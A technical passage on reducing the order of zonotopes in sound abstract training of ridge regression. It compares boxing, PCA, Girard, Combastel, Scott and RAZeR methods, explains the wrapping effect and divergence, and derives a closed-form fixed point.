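$$w_1 = \varepsilon_1 + 0.9\varepsilon_2, \qquad w_2 = 0.9\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.$$

The generators are $(1, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1)$, and the set is a thin diamond along the diagonal, with an area of $4 \times (1 - 0.81) = 0.76$. Boxing gives $w_1 = 1.9\varepsilon'_1$ and $w_2 = 1.9\varepsilon'_2$. This is a square of area $3.8^2 = 14.44$, 19 times the original. (Two symbols replace two here, so the example shows only the loss.)

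Boxing keeps the exact range of each weight, ±1.9, but loses the relation between them. In the original set, the two weights rise and fall together, and their difference is only $0.1\varepsilon_1 - 0.1\varepsilon_2$, or ±0.2. After boxing, the difference is ±3.8. A prediction or gradient step that subtracts one feature from another would get an interval 19 times too wide.

No later operation can repair this because the new symbols have no recorded link to the ones they replace, as with linearisation. Any other quantity that contains $\varepsilon_1$ also loses its relation to the weights.

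### Boxing in other coordinates

An axis-aligned box fits the diamond poorly because the diamond lies at an angle to the axes. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees, with $u = (w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (w_2 - w_1)/\sqrt2$, turns the generators into approximately $(1.344, -0.071)$ and $(1.344, 0.071)$. The box in these coordinates has half-widths of about 2.687 and 0.141. Its area is 1.52, which is twice the diamond's area, compared with 19 times for the unrotated box. Rotated back, the box has the generators $(1.9, 1.9)$ and $(-0.1, 0.1)$. It gives the exact range of ±0.2 for the difference of the weights, but slightly widens the range of each weight, from ±1.9 to ±2.0.

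The same procedure works for any invertible matrix $A$ in place of the rotation. The program multiplies the generators by $A$, boxes them, and multiplies the result by the inverse:

$$\mathbf{R}(Z) = A^{-1}\cdot\mathrm{box}(A \cdot Z).$$

Multiplication by a known matrix is exact, so only the middle step, taking the box, loses precision. The method is sound because $AZ \subseteq \mathrm{box}(AZ)$, and applying $A^{-1}$ to both sides gives $Z \subseteq A^{-1}\,\mathrm{box}(AZ)$. Ordinary boxing is the case $A = I$. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff (2017), in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, write $A$ for the matrix that maps back, so their formula swaps $A$ and $A^{-1}$.

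The difficulty is to find a good $A$. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most, and Kopetzki and colleagues apply it to the generators and their negatives. The directions are the eigenvectors of $GG^\top$. For the diamond,

$$GG^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.81 & 1.80 \\ 1.80 & 1.81 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvectors are the two diagonals, so PCA arrives at the 45-degree rotation by itself. Since the directions are perpendicular, the inverse of the matrix is its transpose. The program never has to invert a matrix, which could be slow or numerically unstable.

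One can also use $d$ of the generators as the columns of $A^{-1}$. The diamond then becomes an exact square in the new coordinates, so boxing it loses no precision. When there are more than $d$ generators, an exhaustive search tries every choice of $d$ and keeps the one with the smallest volume. This soon takes a lot of computation, since with 36 generators in six dimensions there are already 1,947,792 ways to choose six.

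Kopetzki and colleagues also treat the reduction to $d$ generators as an optimisation problem. They choose a square matrix $C$ of new generators to minimise $|\det C|$, which is proportional to the volume, subject to the condition that the absolute values in each row of $C^{-1}G$ add up to at most 1. If the old symbols have the values $\varepsilon$, the new ones need the values $C^{-1}G\varepsilon$, and the condition keeps these between −1 and 1.

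A related condition applies when the new zonotope has more than $d$ generators. Let $Y$ hold the new generators, and suppose both zonotopes have the same centre. The new zonotope encloses the original if there is a matrix $\Gamma$ such that $G = Y\Gamma$ and the absolute values in each row of $\Gamma$ sum to at most 1. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, derive such conditions for a wider class of shapes, and a linear program can check them. The test can reject a valid enclosure, because deciding containment exactly is intractable in general. It is exact if the columns of $Y$ are linearly independent, which includes the case where the reduction leaves $d$ independent generators.

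### Choosing what to merge

A reduction to order 1 merges all the generators, but a reduction to a higher order can leave some unchanged. The established methods differ in how they choose which generators to keep. Girard's and Combastel's methods both keep $(\rho - 1)d$ generators to reach order $\rho$, and enclose the rest in a box.

Girard's method scores each generator by the sum of its absolute entries minus the largest of them, and replaces the generators with the lowest scores by an axis-aligned box that encloses their sum. A generator parallel to an axis scores 0, and boxing it adds no error because its box is the generator itself. Combastel's method boxes the generators with the smallest Euclidean length, on the reasoning that boxing a short generator enlarges the zonotope only slightly.

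Either rule can be the better one. Suppose that a program has to reduce four generators in the plane to three, so it keeps one and boxes the others. Three of the four are $(2,2)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the fourth varies:

| Fourth generator | Area before reduction | After Girard's rule | After Combastel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4, 0)$ | 68 | 68 | 84 |
| $(10, 1)$ | 136 | 192 | 168 |

In the first row, Girard's rule keeps $(2,2)$ and boxes three generators that are already parallel to the axes, which adds no area. Combastel's rule keeps $(4,0)$ because it is the longest, so it boxes the diagonal generator $(2,2)$. In the second row, Girard's rule boxes $(10,1)$, which has a lower score than $(2,2)$ because it is nearly parallel to an axis. Boxing it still adds a lot of area because it is long, even though its tilt is small.

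PCA-based reduction can be combined with a selection of this kind, so that it boxes only the surplus generators, in their own principal directions. Instead of boxing the surplus generators, a method by Scott and colleagues absorbs them into $d$ generators that form a basis, which it finds by Gauss–Jordan elimination. It writes each surplus generator as a linear combination of the basis generators and lengthens these enough to cover it. If $g = v_1g^*_1 + \dots + v_dg^*_d$, absorbing $g$ adds $|v_i|$ times the original $g^*_i$ to each basis generator $g^*_i$. Absorption adds no new generators, so the total falls by the number of surplus ones.

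How well this works depends on the angle between the basis generators. With the diamond's generators as the basis, the surplus generator $(0.1, 0.1)$ is 1/19 of their sum, so absorbing it lengthens both by about 5% and gives an area of 0.842 instead of the exact 0.84. The equally short generator $(0.1, -0.1)$ is $(1, 0.9)$ minus $(0.9, 1)$, so absorbing it doubles both basis generators. The area is then 3.04 instead of 2.28, and the range of each weight is ±3.8 instead of ±2.0. Volume is therefore an imperfect measure of precision, since the area in this second case is a third too large but each weight's interval is almost twice as wide as it should be.

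In *RAZeR*, Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026) describe Scott's method as boxing in the coordinates of the chosen basis. It is therefore a form of transformed boxing that folds the box into existing generators.

### How much the choice matters

Kopetzki and colleagues compared reductions to order 1 on random zonotopes with between 3 and 60 dimensions and initial orders between 2 and 300. They drew the generators' directions uniformly and, for the results they report, the lengths too, and used 100 zonotopes for each combination where a method was fast enough. Their error measure is

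$$R = \left(\frac{\text{volume after reduction}}{\text{volume before}}\right)^{1/d},$$

which is the average factor by which the set grows per dimension. Where the original volume was too expensive to compute, they divided by the volume of the ordinary box instead. The table gives mean values, with mean run times on a laptop in brackets.

| Dimension and initial order | Compared with | Box | PCA | Exhaustive search | Direct optimisation |
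|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, order 2 | original | 1.65 | 1.37 | 1.10 (0.007 s) | 1.12 (0.5 s) |
| 6, order 6 | original | 1.67 | 1.59 (0.001 s) | 1.45 (556 s) | 1.39 (3.4 s) |
| 15, order 5 | box | 1 | 0.93 (0.001 s) | 0.96 (295 s, limited search) | 0.85 (24 s) |
| 15, order 300 | box | 1 | 0.999 (0.04 s) | – | 0.99 (64 s) |
| 60, order 10 | box | 1 | 0.92 (0.004 s) | – | – |

Small differences in $R$ can mean large differences in volume. In six dimensions a factor of 1.67 per dimension multiplies the volume by about 22. In 60 dimensions a ratio of 0.924, the unrounded figure in the last row, leaves less than 1% of the box's volume. (Kopetzki and colleagues write that boxing gives one to two times the original volume in low dimensions, but those are values of $R$.)

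The optimisation gave the tightest sets in most of the small and medium cases, but it would have to run after every gradient step during training. At 3.4 seconds per run, 1,000 steps with six weights would take nearly an hour, compared with about a second for PCA. From 20 dimensions upwards, only PCA and ordinary boxing had feasible run times. A method that groups generators by direction often gave tight sets but had bad outliers, including one with $R$ close to 22.

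PCA's lead over the box shrinks as the initial order rises, from 7% per dimension at order 5 to 0.1% at order 300 in 15 dimensions. This is probably because the zonotopes were generated randomly, and among thousands of random directions none stands out, so rotating the box hardly helps. The generators that arise in training need not be random. When features are correlated, some combinations of weights are much more uncertain than others, as in the diamond, so the choice of coordinates should matter more than in these tests.

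Balakhnov, Savin and Klimchik (2023), in *Robust Explicit Model Predictive Control for Hybrid Linear Systems with Parameter Uncertainties*, found almost no difference between seven reduction methods, including Girard's, Combastel's, Scott's and PCA, when they applied them to the sets of states that a controlled pendulum could reach. The mean excess volume was between 0.673% and 0.675% for all seven, and the maximum was between 1.981% and 1.995%. They conjecture that the geometry of the sets determines the error and that other criteria can decide which method to use.

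This conjecture is stronger than the evidence supports. The sets were only two-dimensional and came from a single trajectory, and every method reduced the same sets, so none had to deal with its own earlier errors. The reductions also made the results less than 2% worse in every case, so the methods could differ only slightly.

In an example from the same article, two successive reductions produce a zonotope with three times the exact area. Balakhnov and colleagues propose a method that selects generators by their position in the matrix, because it has to run inside a convex optimisation problem, where sorting by size isn't possible. They reduce $(4,4)$, $(2,1)$, $(2,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,1)$ to four generators, then add another $(1,1)$ and reduce to four again. The second reduction boxes the long diagonal generator $(4,4)$, leaving a rectangle of area 396, compared with an exact area of 132.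 If Girard's rule is used for the second reduction instead, it keeps $(4,4)$ and the area stays below 300.

Krsmanović and colleagues tested reductions inside complete calculations, where each step starts from the previous step's reduced set. They ran each method 44 times, on eleven scenarios from the analysis of nonlinear systems, each at orders 3, 5, 10 and 20. Girard's method completed 43 runs and Combastel's 39. PCA completed only 18 and Scott's method 9, because in the other runs the sets grew until the analysis failed. Kopetzki and colleagues had found PCA consistently tighter than the box in single reductions. The two experiments also differ in their sets and target orders, but a method's result on one reduction evidently does not reliably predict how it performs when errors accumulate over many.

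RAZeR decides whether to box or absorb each surplus generator by comparing how much each choice would contribute to the half-widths after the next step, summed over all coordinates. Let $M$ be the matrix by which that step multiplies the set. Boxing a generator $g$ contributes the sum of the entries of $|M||g|$, where the bars denote entrywise absolute values. Absorbing $g = G^*v$ into a basis $G^*$ contributes the sum of the entries of $|MG^*||v|$. RAZeR absorbs the generators for which the second sum is smaller, then applies Girard's method to the rest.

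For example, a gradient step on two strongly correlated features might multiply the uncertain part of the weights by

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the diamond's generators as the basis, RAZeR absorbs the generator $(1, 1)$, because absorbing it contributes 0.2 and boxing it would contribute 1.8. It boxes $(1, -1)$, because boxing contributes 1.8 and absorbing would contribute 3.8. Boxing and absorbing are both sound for any $M$, so a poor prediction of the next step affects only precision.

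RAZeR completed all 44 runs. According to Krsmanović and colleagues, it matched or beat the best of the four older methods in 82% of cases and took about 10% longer on average. It did worse in the ROBE and JET scenarios, which they attribute to inaccurate predictions of the next step. In JET at order 3, the measured variable had a final width of 0.159 with RAZeR and 0.0276 with Scott's method, although Scott's method failed in most of the other runs. The next step would be easy to predict in gradient descent for ridge regression, because the matrix that multiplies the fresh part of the weights, before linearisation adds its errors, is the same at every step. These experiments all concern dynamical systems, so they don't show whether RAZeR would help with ridge regression.

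### In training, merge only the fresh symbols

All these methods treat a zonotope as a set of points and can merge any of its generators. In training, some generators belong to data symbols, which tie each model to its dataset in the joint concretisation.

The one-record example with the feature $x = 1 + 0.2\varepsilon$ and the label 1 shows what happens if a program merges them anyway. Near the optimum, the weight is about $1 - 0.2\varepsilon$. Its prediction is $(1 + 0.2\varepsilon)(1 - 0.2\varepsilon) = 1 - 0.04\varepsilon^2$, so the error is at most 0.04, and with $\eta = 1/4$ the next gradient step moves the weight by at most 0.024. Boxing the weight turns it into $1 - 0.2\varepsilon'$, which has the same range. But the enclosure now also pairs the largest feature, 1.2, with the largest weight, 1.2. This pair has an error of 0.44, so the next step moves its weight by 0.264, eleven times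 the true maximum.

*Learning from Uncertain Data* therefore restricts order reduction to the fresh symbols. With the weights split as before into constants $w_R$, terms with data symbols $w_D$ and terms with fresh symbols $w_N$, the reduction is

$$\mathbf{R}(w) = w_R + w_D + A^{-1}\cdot\mathrm{box}(A \cdot w_N).$$

Each reduction leaves the coefficients of the data symbols unchanged, so it preserves the linear part of the relation between model and dataset. The box encloses only the terms whose dependence on the data was already lost in linearisation.

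Absorption needs even more care than boxing. Suppose a label is $\varepsilon_1$ and the weight is $\varepsilon_1 + 0.5\varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_2$ is a fresh symbol. Absorbing the second term into the first gives $1.5\varepsilon_1$, which has the same range. But for the dataset with $\varepsilon_1 = 0$, the weight could lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and the new form allows only 0. The result still covers every possible weight, but not every possible pair of label and weight, so later steps could miss models that training produces. A program can safely absorb fresh symbols into other fresh symbols, which amounts to using the generators of those other symbols as the columns of $A^{-1}$.

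The restriction also removes most of the selection decisions. The program merges all the fresh symbols at every step, so it does not need Girard's score or Combastel's lengths, and only $A$ must still be chosen.

With $p$ data symbols and $d$ weights, the reduced weights contain at most $p + d$ symbols, however long training runs. For the ten uncertain records and a model with two weights, each step after the first few creates 195 fresh symbols under the monomial rule. The reduction replaces these and the two left over from the previous step with just two symbols, so the total returns to 12 each time. Without reduction, the total would have passed a million by the fifth step.

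The cap is low only if few cells are uncertain. With 100 uncertain cells in separate records and five weights, it is 105, or an order of 21. A general-purpose reduction to order 5 would keep 20 generators and have to merge at least 80 of the data symbols. The cap also applies only between steps. In this example, linearisation creates 16,050 fresh symbols before each reduction. *Learning from Uncertain Data* gives the general growth within a step as proportional to $p^2q$, where $q$ is the number of symbols in the weights.

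## Why a bounded number of symbols does not bound the error

Order reduction caps the number of symbols in the weights, so every training step takes about the same time however long training runs. The computed sets still may not converge, even if each step is sound and adds little error. This can happen even for ridge regression, where gradient descent should shrink old errors because it contracts: two runs on the same dataset that start from different weights get closer together.

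Limiting the number of error symbols does not bound the error, because merging symbols adds error in proportion to the size of the set. The abstract step can therefore enlarge the set even when the gradient step shrinks it. If the gradient step shrinks the set by 2% and merging then enlarges it by 8%, the set grows by about 6% at every step. If merging instead added a fixed amount of error per step, the shrinking from the gradient step would keep the error bounded.

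### The recurrence for the box

After each reduction, the fresh part of the weights is a box in the coordinates given by $A$. Let the vector $k$ hold its half-widths. The next step changes them in three ways:

- The known part of the gradient multiplies the fresh weights by $M = (1 - 2\eta\lambda)I - \frac{2\eta}{n}X_R^\top X_R$. In the coordinates of the box, this matrix is $AMA^{-1}$. Boxing adds up absolute values, so the half-widths become $|AMA^{-1}|k$, where the bars denote entrywise absolute values.
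- Uncertain features multiply the fresh weights by data symbols. Linearisation replaces these products with new symbols whose coefficients are also proportional to $k$. They add $Pk$, for some non-negative matrix $P$.
- The remaining non-linear terms do not involve the fresh weights. Once the other parts of the weights have settled, these terms add the same vector $c_0$ at every step.

Together this gives

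$$k' = c_0 + Ck, \qquad C = |AMA^{-1}| + P.$$

An appendix to *Learning from Uncertain Data* derives the same equation with $k' = k$, as the condition for the box to stop changing.

Whether the half-widths converge depends on the *spectral radius* of $C$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If it is below 1, they converge to $(I - C)^{-1}c_0$ from every starting box. Otherwise, let $\rho \geq 1$ be the spectral radius. Since $C$ has no negative entries, there is a non-negative vector $v \neq 0$ with $v^\top C = \rho v^\top$, and therefore

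$$v^\top k' = v^\top c_0 + \rho\, v^\top k.$$

This weighted sum of the half-widths never shrinks, and it grows without bound if $v^\top c_0$ is positive.

### Three correlated features

The first source of growth, $|AMA^{-1}|$, can cause divergence even when all the training data are certain. Take three features with

$$\frac{1}{n}X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 2\eta = 0.1, \qquad \lambda = 0.$$

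Standardised features with pairwise correlations of 0.8 give this matrix. Suppose that the starting weights are uncertain, each within 1 of its optimal value. Measured from the optimum, the weights then start in the cube with half-widths of 1, and each gradient step multiplies them by

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.08 & -0.08 \\ -0.08 & 0.9 & -0.08 \\ -0.08 & -0.08 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix multiplies vectors along $(1,1,1)$ by 0.74 and vectors perpendicular to it by 0.98. After 200 steps, at most 1.8% of the initial distance from the optimum remains.

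Boxing in the original coordinates replaces $M$ with $|M|$, whose rows all sum to $0.9 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 1.06$. The cube therefore grows by 6% per step, or about 115,000-fold in 200 steps. The table gives the half-width of the first weight's range. (A program would not need to merge anything here, because three symbols stay three, but the example isolates the effect of merging.)

| Steps | Without merging | Boxing in the original coordinates | Boxing along the eigenvectors |
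|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 1.098 | 1.124 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.79 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 18.4 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.023 | 115,000 | 0.029 |

The first box gives each weight's range exactly. Suppose the first weight is too high by 1 and the other two are too low by 1. Because the features rise and fall together, the predictions depend mostly on the sum of these errors, which is −1. The gradient step therefore raises all three weights, including the one that is already too high, and changes the errors from $(1, -1, -1)$ to $(1.06, -0.9, -0.9)$.

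The loss appears at the second step. The box around the new set also contains the corner $(1.06, -1.06, -1.06)$, which no run can reach. From that corner, the next step takes the first weight to 1.124 instead of 1.098, and the next box has a corner even further out. Krsmanović and colleagues call this kind of difference, here 0.026, the *wrapping cost* of a generator.

Boxing along the eigenvectors of $M$ avoids the problem. The table uses the directions $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,0)$ and $(1,1,-2)$. Since $M$ only rescales each of them, a box in these coordinates remains a box, and $|AMA^{-1}|$ is diagonal with entries 0.74, 0.98 and 0.98. The initial change of coordinates more than doubles the first weight's range, because the original cube is not aligned with the new directions, but boxing adds no error in later steps. PCA would find suitable directions here, because the generators after the first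 step are the columns of $M$ and $MM^\top$ has the same eigenvectors as $M$.

### Regularisation and the learning rate

Ridge regularisation also helps, because it subtracts $0.1\lambda$ from each diagonal entry of $M$. The rows of $|M|$ then sum to $1.06 - 0.1\lambda$, so boxing in the original coordinates contracts when $\lambda$ is above 0.6. However, regularisation also shrinks the trained weights. At $\lambda = 0.6$, they keep 81% of their unregularised component along $(1,1,1)$ but only 25% of their components in the perpendicular directions, which express how the features' effects differ. An analyst who chose $\lambda$ for accuracy might not want so much shrinkage.

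A smaller learning rate does not help. With $2\eta = h$, the box grows by a factor of $1 + 0.6h$ per step, while gradient descent shrinks the slow directions by a factor of $1 - 0.2h$. Both effects weaken together, so a smaller rate needs proportionally more steps for the same progress. At $h = 0.01$, the box grows by only 0.6% per step, but training needs about 2,000 steps instead of 200, and the box grows about 157,000-fold in total. For small $h$, the box grows by roughly the cube of the factor by which the slow directions shrink. A larger rate does not help either, because $1 + 0.6h$ exceeds 1 at every learning rate for which gradient descent converges in this example.

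### The wrapping effect

Researchers in interval analysis have long called this problem the *wrapping effect*. Following Lohner, Revol (2022) describes it in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* as the overestimation that comes from enclosing a set in a simple shape. When each enclosure is the starting point for the next step, the computed set can grow exponentially even if the true set stays small.

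Revol's example is a digital filter that computes each output from a nearly constant input and the two previous outputs, which it multiplies by 1.8 and −0.9. The true outputs settle at about 14. The computed intervals are 0.1 wide at the first step, 117 at the tenth and about $4 \times 10^{170}$ at the five-hundredth. The iteration matrix has a spectral radius of about 0.95, but the matrix of its entries' absolute values has a spectral radius of about 2.2. Revol reports that Mayer and Warnke proved that if this second radius is below 1, the intervals have a fixed point that does not depend on the starting interval. If it is above 1, no fixed point exists.

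The signs of the entries therefore matter. *Assessment of the Accuracy of Interval Observers by a Zonotopic Approach*, by Rauh, Jaulin and Lahme, describes a similar condition for estimating the state of a physical system from imprecise measurements. The interval bounds remain valid and bounded if the system is stable and the off-diagonal entries of its matrix are non-negative. A change of coordinates can sometimes make these entries non-negative.

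In ridge regression with a small learning rate, $M$ has no negative entries if no two features are positively correlated. Then $|M| = M$, and boxing in the original coordinates contracts whenever gradient descent does. With only two features, reversing the sign of one if necessary always meets this condition, and it changes neither the eigenvalues of $M$ nor the size of the box. With three positively correlated features, any choice of reversals leaves at least one pair positively correlated, so the smallest examples of this kind of divergence have three features.

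Ridge regression has another advantage over iterations in general, because $X^\top X$ is symmetric and $M$ therefore always has perpendicular eigenvectors. Revol notes that no overestimation occurs in that ideal case. For other matrices, the established remedy is Lohner's method, which recomputes the coordinates at every step. In Revol's tests with 10- and 100-dimensional matrices, this method and three other ways of boxing at every step all diverged after about 30 to 50 steps.

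Computing only every $m$-th iterate, with $m$ large enough that $|M^m|$ has a spectral radius below 1, preserved convergence with little overhead. In the three-feature example, merging every 14 steps is just enough to stop the box growing, and merging every 20 steps leaves a half-width of 0.31 after 200 steps. With uncertain features, however, symbols accumulate between merges. Their number stays manageable under the product rule but grows exponentially under the monomial rule.

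### Growth from linearised products

The second source of growth, the matrix $P$, needs neither several weights nor correlated features. Take the one-record example again, with the label 1, $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = 1/4$, and let the feature be $x = 1 + r\varepsilon$. A gradient step multiplies the fresh part of the weight by

$$1 - \tfrac12 x^2 = 0.5 - r\varepsilon - \tfrac12 r^2\varepsilon^2.$$

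The monomial rule treats the three terms as unrelated, so $C = 0.5 + r + \tfrac12 r^2$. The constant part is $c_0 = \tfrac12(r^2 + r^3)$. For $r = 0.2$, $C = 0.72$ and $c_0 = 0.024$, so the half-width of the fresh part settles at $0.024/(1 - 0.72) \approx 0.086$. The optimal weight is $1/x$, which gives its true range.

| $r$ | $C$ | Computed range of the weight | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.71 to 1.29 | 0.83 to 1.25 |
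| 0.3 | 0.845 | 0.32 to 1.68 | 0.77 to 1.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | −5.0 to 7.0 | 0.71 to 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.125 | diverges | 0.67 to 2.00 |

Ordinary training converges for every possible feature value in this table. At $r = 0.4$, the abstract run also converges, but to a range too wide to be useful. The computed sets diverge when $r$ is at least $\sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41$, and lowering the learning rate does not change this threshold.

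A sharper linearisation could prevent divergence in this case. For $r = 0.5$, the true multiplier lies between −0.125 and 0.875, so a program that bounded it as a whole would get a contraction. With many uncertain cells and several weights, this requires bounding polynomials in many error symbols, which is the NP-hard problem described earlier.

The two sources also add up. In the three-feature example, boxing along the eigenvectors leaves diagonal entries of 0.98 in $C$ for the slow directions. If features are uncertain and linearisation adds 0.02 or more to either entry, the spectral radius is at least 1. So when features are correlated, a small amount of uncertainty can bring the spectral radius to 1 even in the best coordinates.

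*Learning from Uncertain Data* reports a run on a real example in which abstract training with linearisation and order reduction produces larger and larger sets, even though a zonotope containing all the optimal models exists. In another run, the set is close to its fixed point after 200 steps.

### Recognising convergence

An *abstract fixed point* is a set of models, paired with their datasets, that one abstract training step maps to itself. It contains the optimal model for every possible dataset. Gradient descent on any dataset, starting from weights that the set pairs with it, converges to the optimum and never leaves the set, because the abstract step is sound. The same argument holds if the next set lies inside the current one, so a program could stop as soon as it detects this.

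Kulmburg and Althoff (2021), in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, prove that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, even if the inner one is a cube. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Failure of containment is easier to confirm than containment, because a single point of the inner zonotope that lies outside the outer one is enough, and a linear program can check such a point. The obvious way to prove containment is to check every corner of the inner zonotope, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of generators.

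Kulmburg and Althoff give algorithms for zonotope containment that take polynomial time if the dimension, or the number of generators of either zonotope, is fixed. But the exponent grows with the dimension, which in training includes every uncertain cell and every weight. With ten uncertain cells and two weights, a zonotope of order 2 can have almost five million faces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* gives strong evidence that no algorithm can avoid an exponent that grows with the dimension. It proves that deciding whether a small neural network ever has a positive output is hard when the dimension is the parameter. Froese and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problem*, describe that question as equivalent to zonotope non-containment.

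Good approximate tests for containment exist, such as the linear program of Sadraddini and Tedrake from the previous section. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, prove a result about the linear program's precision that explains why it is reliable in practice. Kulmburg and Althoff found that the linear program confirms containment quickly, while searching for a point of the inner zonotope that lies outside the outer one refutes containment faster. They recommend running both in parallel.

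The hardness result concerns zonotopes in general, and it matters less if the program merges only fresh symbols. If each uncertain cell has its own symbol, a pair of zonotopes can agree on a dataset only if their data symbols have the same values. Let $w_R$ and $W$ be the constants and the data symbols' coefficients in the current weights, let a prime mark their values after the next step, and let $A$ stay the same. The next set then lies inside the current one exactly when

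$$|A(w_R' - w_R)| + |A(W' - W)|\mathbf{1} + k' \leq k$$

in every coordinate, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones.

This test takes little computation, but it can fail at every step of a convergent run. In the one-record example with $r = 0.2$, the half-width rises from 0 to 0.024, 0.041, 0.054 and on towards 0.086, so each set is slightly larger than the one before. A program can avoid this by testing a slightly larger set. The next step takes a half-width of 0.09 to $0.024 + 0.72 \times 0.09 = 0.0888$, which is smaller, so the set with half-width 0.09 contains every optimal weight. If the run diverges because the spectral radius of $C$ is above 1, enlarging the box in the same coordinates cannot make the test succeed.

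### Stopping after finitely many steps

Soundness does not require a fixed point, because real training stops after finitely many steps. Sound steps compose, so after 200 abstract steps the set contains the weights that 200 gradient steps would produce on each possible dataset. If the analyst trains for exactly 200 steps from known weights, this set covers the resulting models. It may describe them better than a fixed point would, since training may stop well before the optimum.

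Error bounds can become too wide to be useful even when training runs for a finite number of steps. Suppose that in the three-feature example, each step adds a new independent error of up to 0.001 to each weight. If the program boxes the errors in the original coordinates, their half-width is 0.013 after 10 steps, 0.29 after 50 and about 1,900 after 200. Without merging, the half-widths are 0.011, 0.041 and 0.064. A short run can therefore give useful bounds even if the iteration diverges, but training in this example needs about 200 steps to come within 2% of the optimum. In the experiments of Krsmanović and colleagues, some runs with established reduction methods also failed because the sets exploded, although every run had a finite number of steps.

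Rounding alone can cause the same failure, but later. If every step introduces new rounding errors of $10^{-16}$ and merging encloses them in a box aligned with the original coordinate axes, the box's half-width reaches 1 after about 580 steps.

A finite run also covers only the steps that the program has computed. If training continues until the loss stops improving, it may stop at different steps for different datasets, and the set after step 200 need not contain a model that stopped at step 150 or step 300. The program can keep the set from every step up to some maximum, but training must then be guaranteed to stop by that step for every possible dataset. Covering the optimal models also requires a bound on how far each dataset's weights are from their optimum when the run ends.

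## A fixed point computed without iterating: ridge regression

For ridge regression, a program can compute an abstract fixed point by solving linear equations, without taking any abstract gradient steps. *Learning from Uncertain Data* derives these equations for its method, Zorro. Since the fixed point contains the optimal model for every possible dataset, it provides the bound that a finite run does not provide. The software that Hu and colleagues demonstrate, which produced the savings interval in the first section, uses the same closed form.

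### Solving for the weights in three parts

As before, the weights are the sum of a constant part $w_R$, a part $w_D$ in the data symbols and a part $w_N$ in the fresh symbols. An abstract gradient step changes each part by the matching part of the gradient. The constant part of the gradient depends only on $w_R$, the part in data symbols depends on $w_R$ and $w_D$, and the part in fresh symbols depends on all three. The program can therefore solve for $w_R$ first, use it to solve for $w_D$, and then use both to solve for $w_N$.

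This order depends on the monomial rule, because its fresh symbols add nothing to $w_R$ or $w_D$. With the square rule, the extra constants would make $w_R$ depend on $w_D$, so the program would have to solve for both together.

The constant part stops changing when its gradient is zero:

$$X_R^\top X_R w_R - X_R^\top y_R + n\lambda w_R = 0.$$

With $H = X_R^\top X_R + n\lambda I$, the solution is

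$$w_R = H^{-1}X_R^\top y_R.$$

This is ordinary ridge regression on the dataset that has every uncertain cell at its midpoint.

Setting the gradient's data-symbol part to zero gives

$$w_D = H^{-1}\left(X_S^\top y_R + X_R^\top y_S - (X_R^\top X_S + X_S^\top X_R)\,w_R\right).$$

(The preprint omits the transpose in $X_S^\top y_R$ here too.) The formula is easier to read with its terms regrouped:

$$w_D = H^{-1}\left(X_S^\top (y_R - X_R w_R) + X_R^\top (y_S - X_S w_R)\right).$$

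The first term in the brackets is large when an uncertain feature belongs to a record that the midpoint model predicts badly. In the second, an error in a feature acts like an error in the label, scaled by that feature's weight.

Differentiating the exact solution $(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$ at the midpoint dataset gives the same expression. So $w_R + w_D$ is the first-order Taylor expansion of the true optimal weights, and $w_N$ only has to cover the error of that expansion.

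### The half-widths of the fresh part

After order reduction, the fresh part is a box in the coordinates given by $A$. With half-widths $k$, it is $w_N = A^{-1}\mathrm{diag}(k)\,\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ is a vector of $d$ fresh symbols. Once the other two parts have settled, a step turns $k$ into $c_0 + Ck$, as in the previous section. At a fixed point the half-widths stay the same, so

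$$(I - C)\,k = c_0, \qquad k \geq 0.$$

The step still replaces the fresh symbols with new ones, but this doesn't change the set of model-dataset pairs, because no other quantity contains the old symbols. The data symbols must keep their names and coefficients.

Computing $C$ and $c_0$ takes three ingredients:

- The matrix $Q = A X_R^\top X_R A^{-1}$, with entries $q_{ij}$, comes from the midpoint features.
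- The higher-order terms multiply $w_N$ by $U = X_R^\top X_S + X_S^\top X_R + X_S^\top X_S$. Each entry of $AUA^{-1}$ is a polynomial in the data symbols, and $s_{ij}$ is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.
- The higher-order terms without $w_N$ are $a = U w_D + X_S^\top X_S w_R - X_S^\top y_S$. Let $b_i$ be the sum of the absolute coefficients in coordinate $i$ of $Aa$.

With $S$ for the matrix of the $s_{ij}$, the recurrence has

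$$C = \left|(1 - 2\eta\lambda)I - \tfrac{2\eta}{n}Q\right| + \tfrac{2\eta}{n}S, \qquad c_0 = \tfrac{2\eta}{n}\,b.$$

If $\eta$ is small enough, the diagonal entries between the bars are non-negative and the bars affect only the others. Dividing $(I - C)k = c_0$ by $2\eta/n$ then gives one equation for each coordinate:

$$(n\lambda + q_{ii} - s_{ii})\,k_i - \sum_{j \neq i}(|q_{ij}| + s_{ij})\,k_j = b_i.$$

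This system has the form $Bk = b$, where $B$ is its matrix. The learning rate $\eta$ does not appear in the system, so the same box is a fixed point for every sufficiently small $\eta$.

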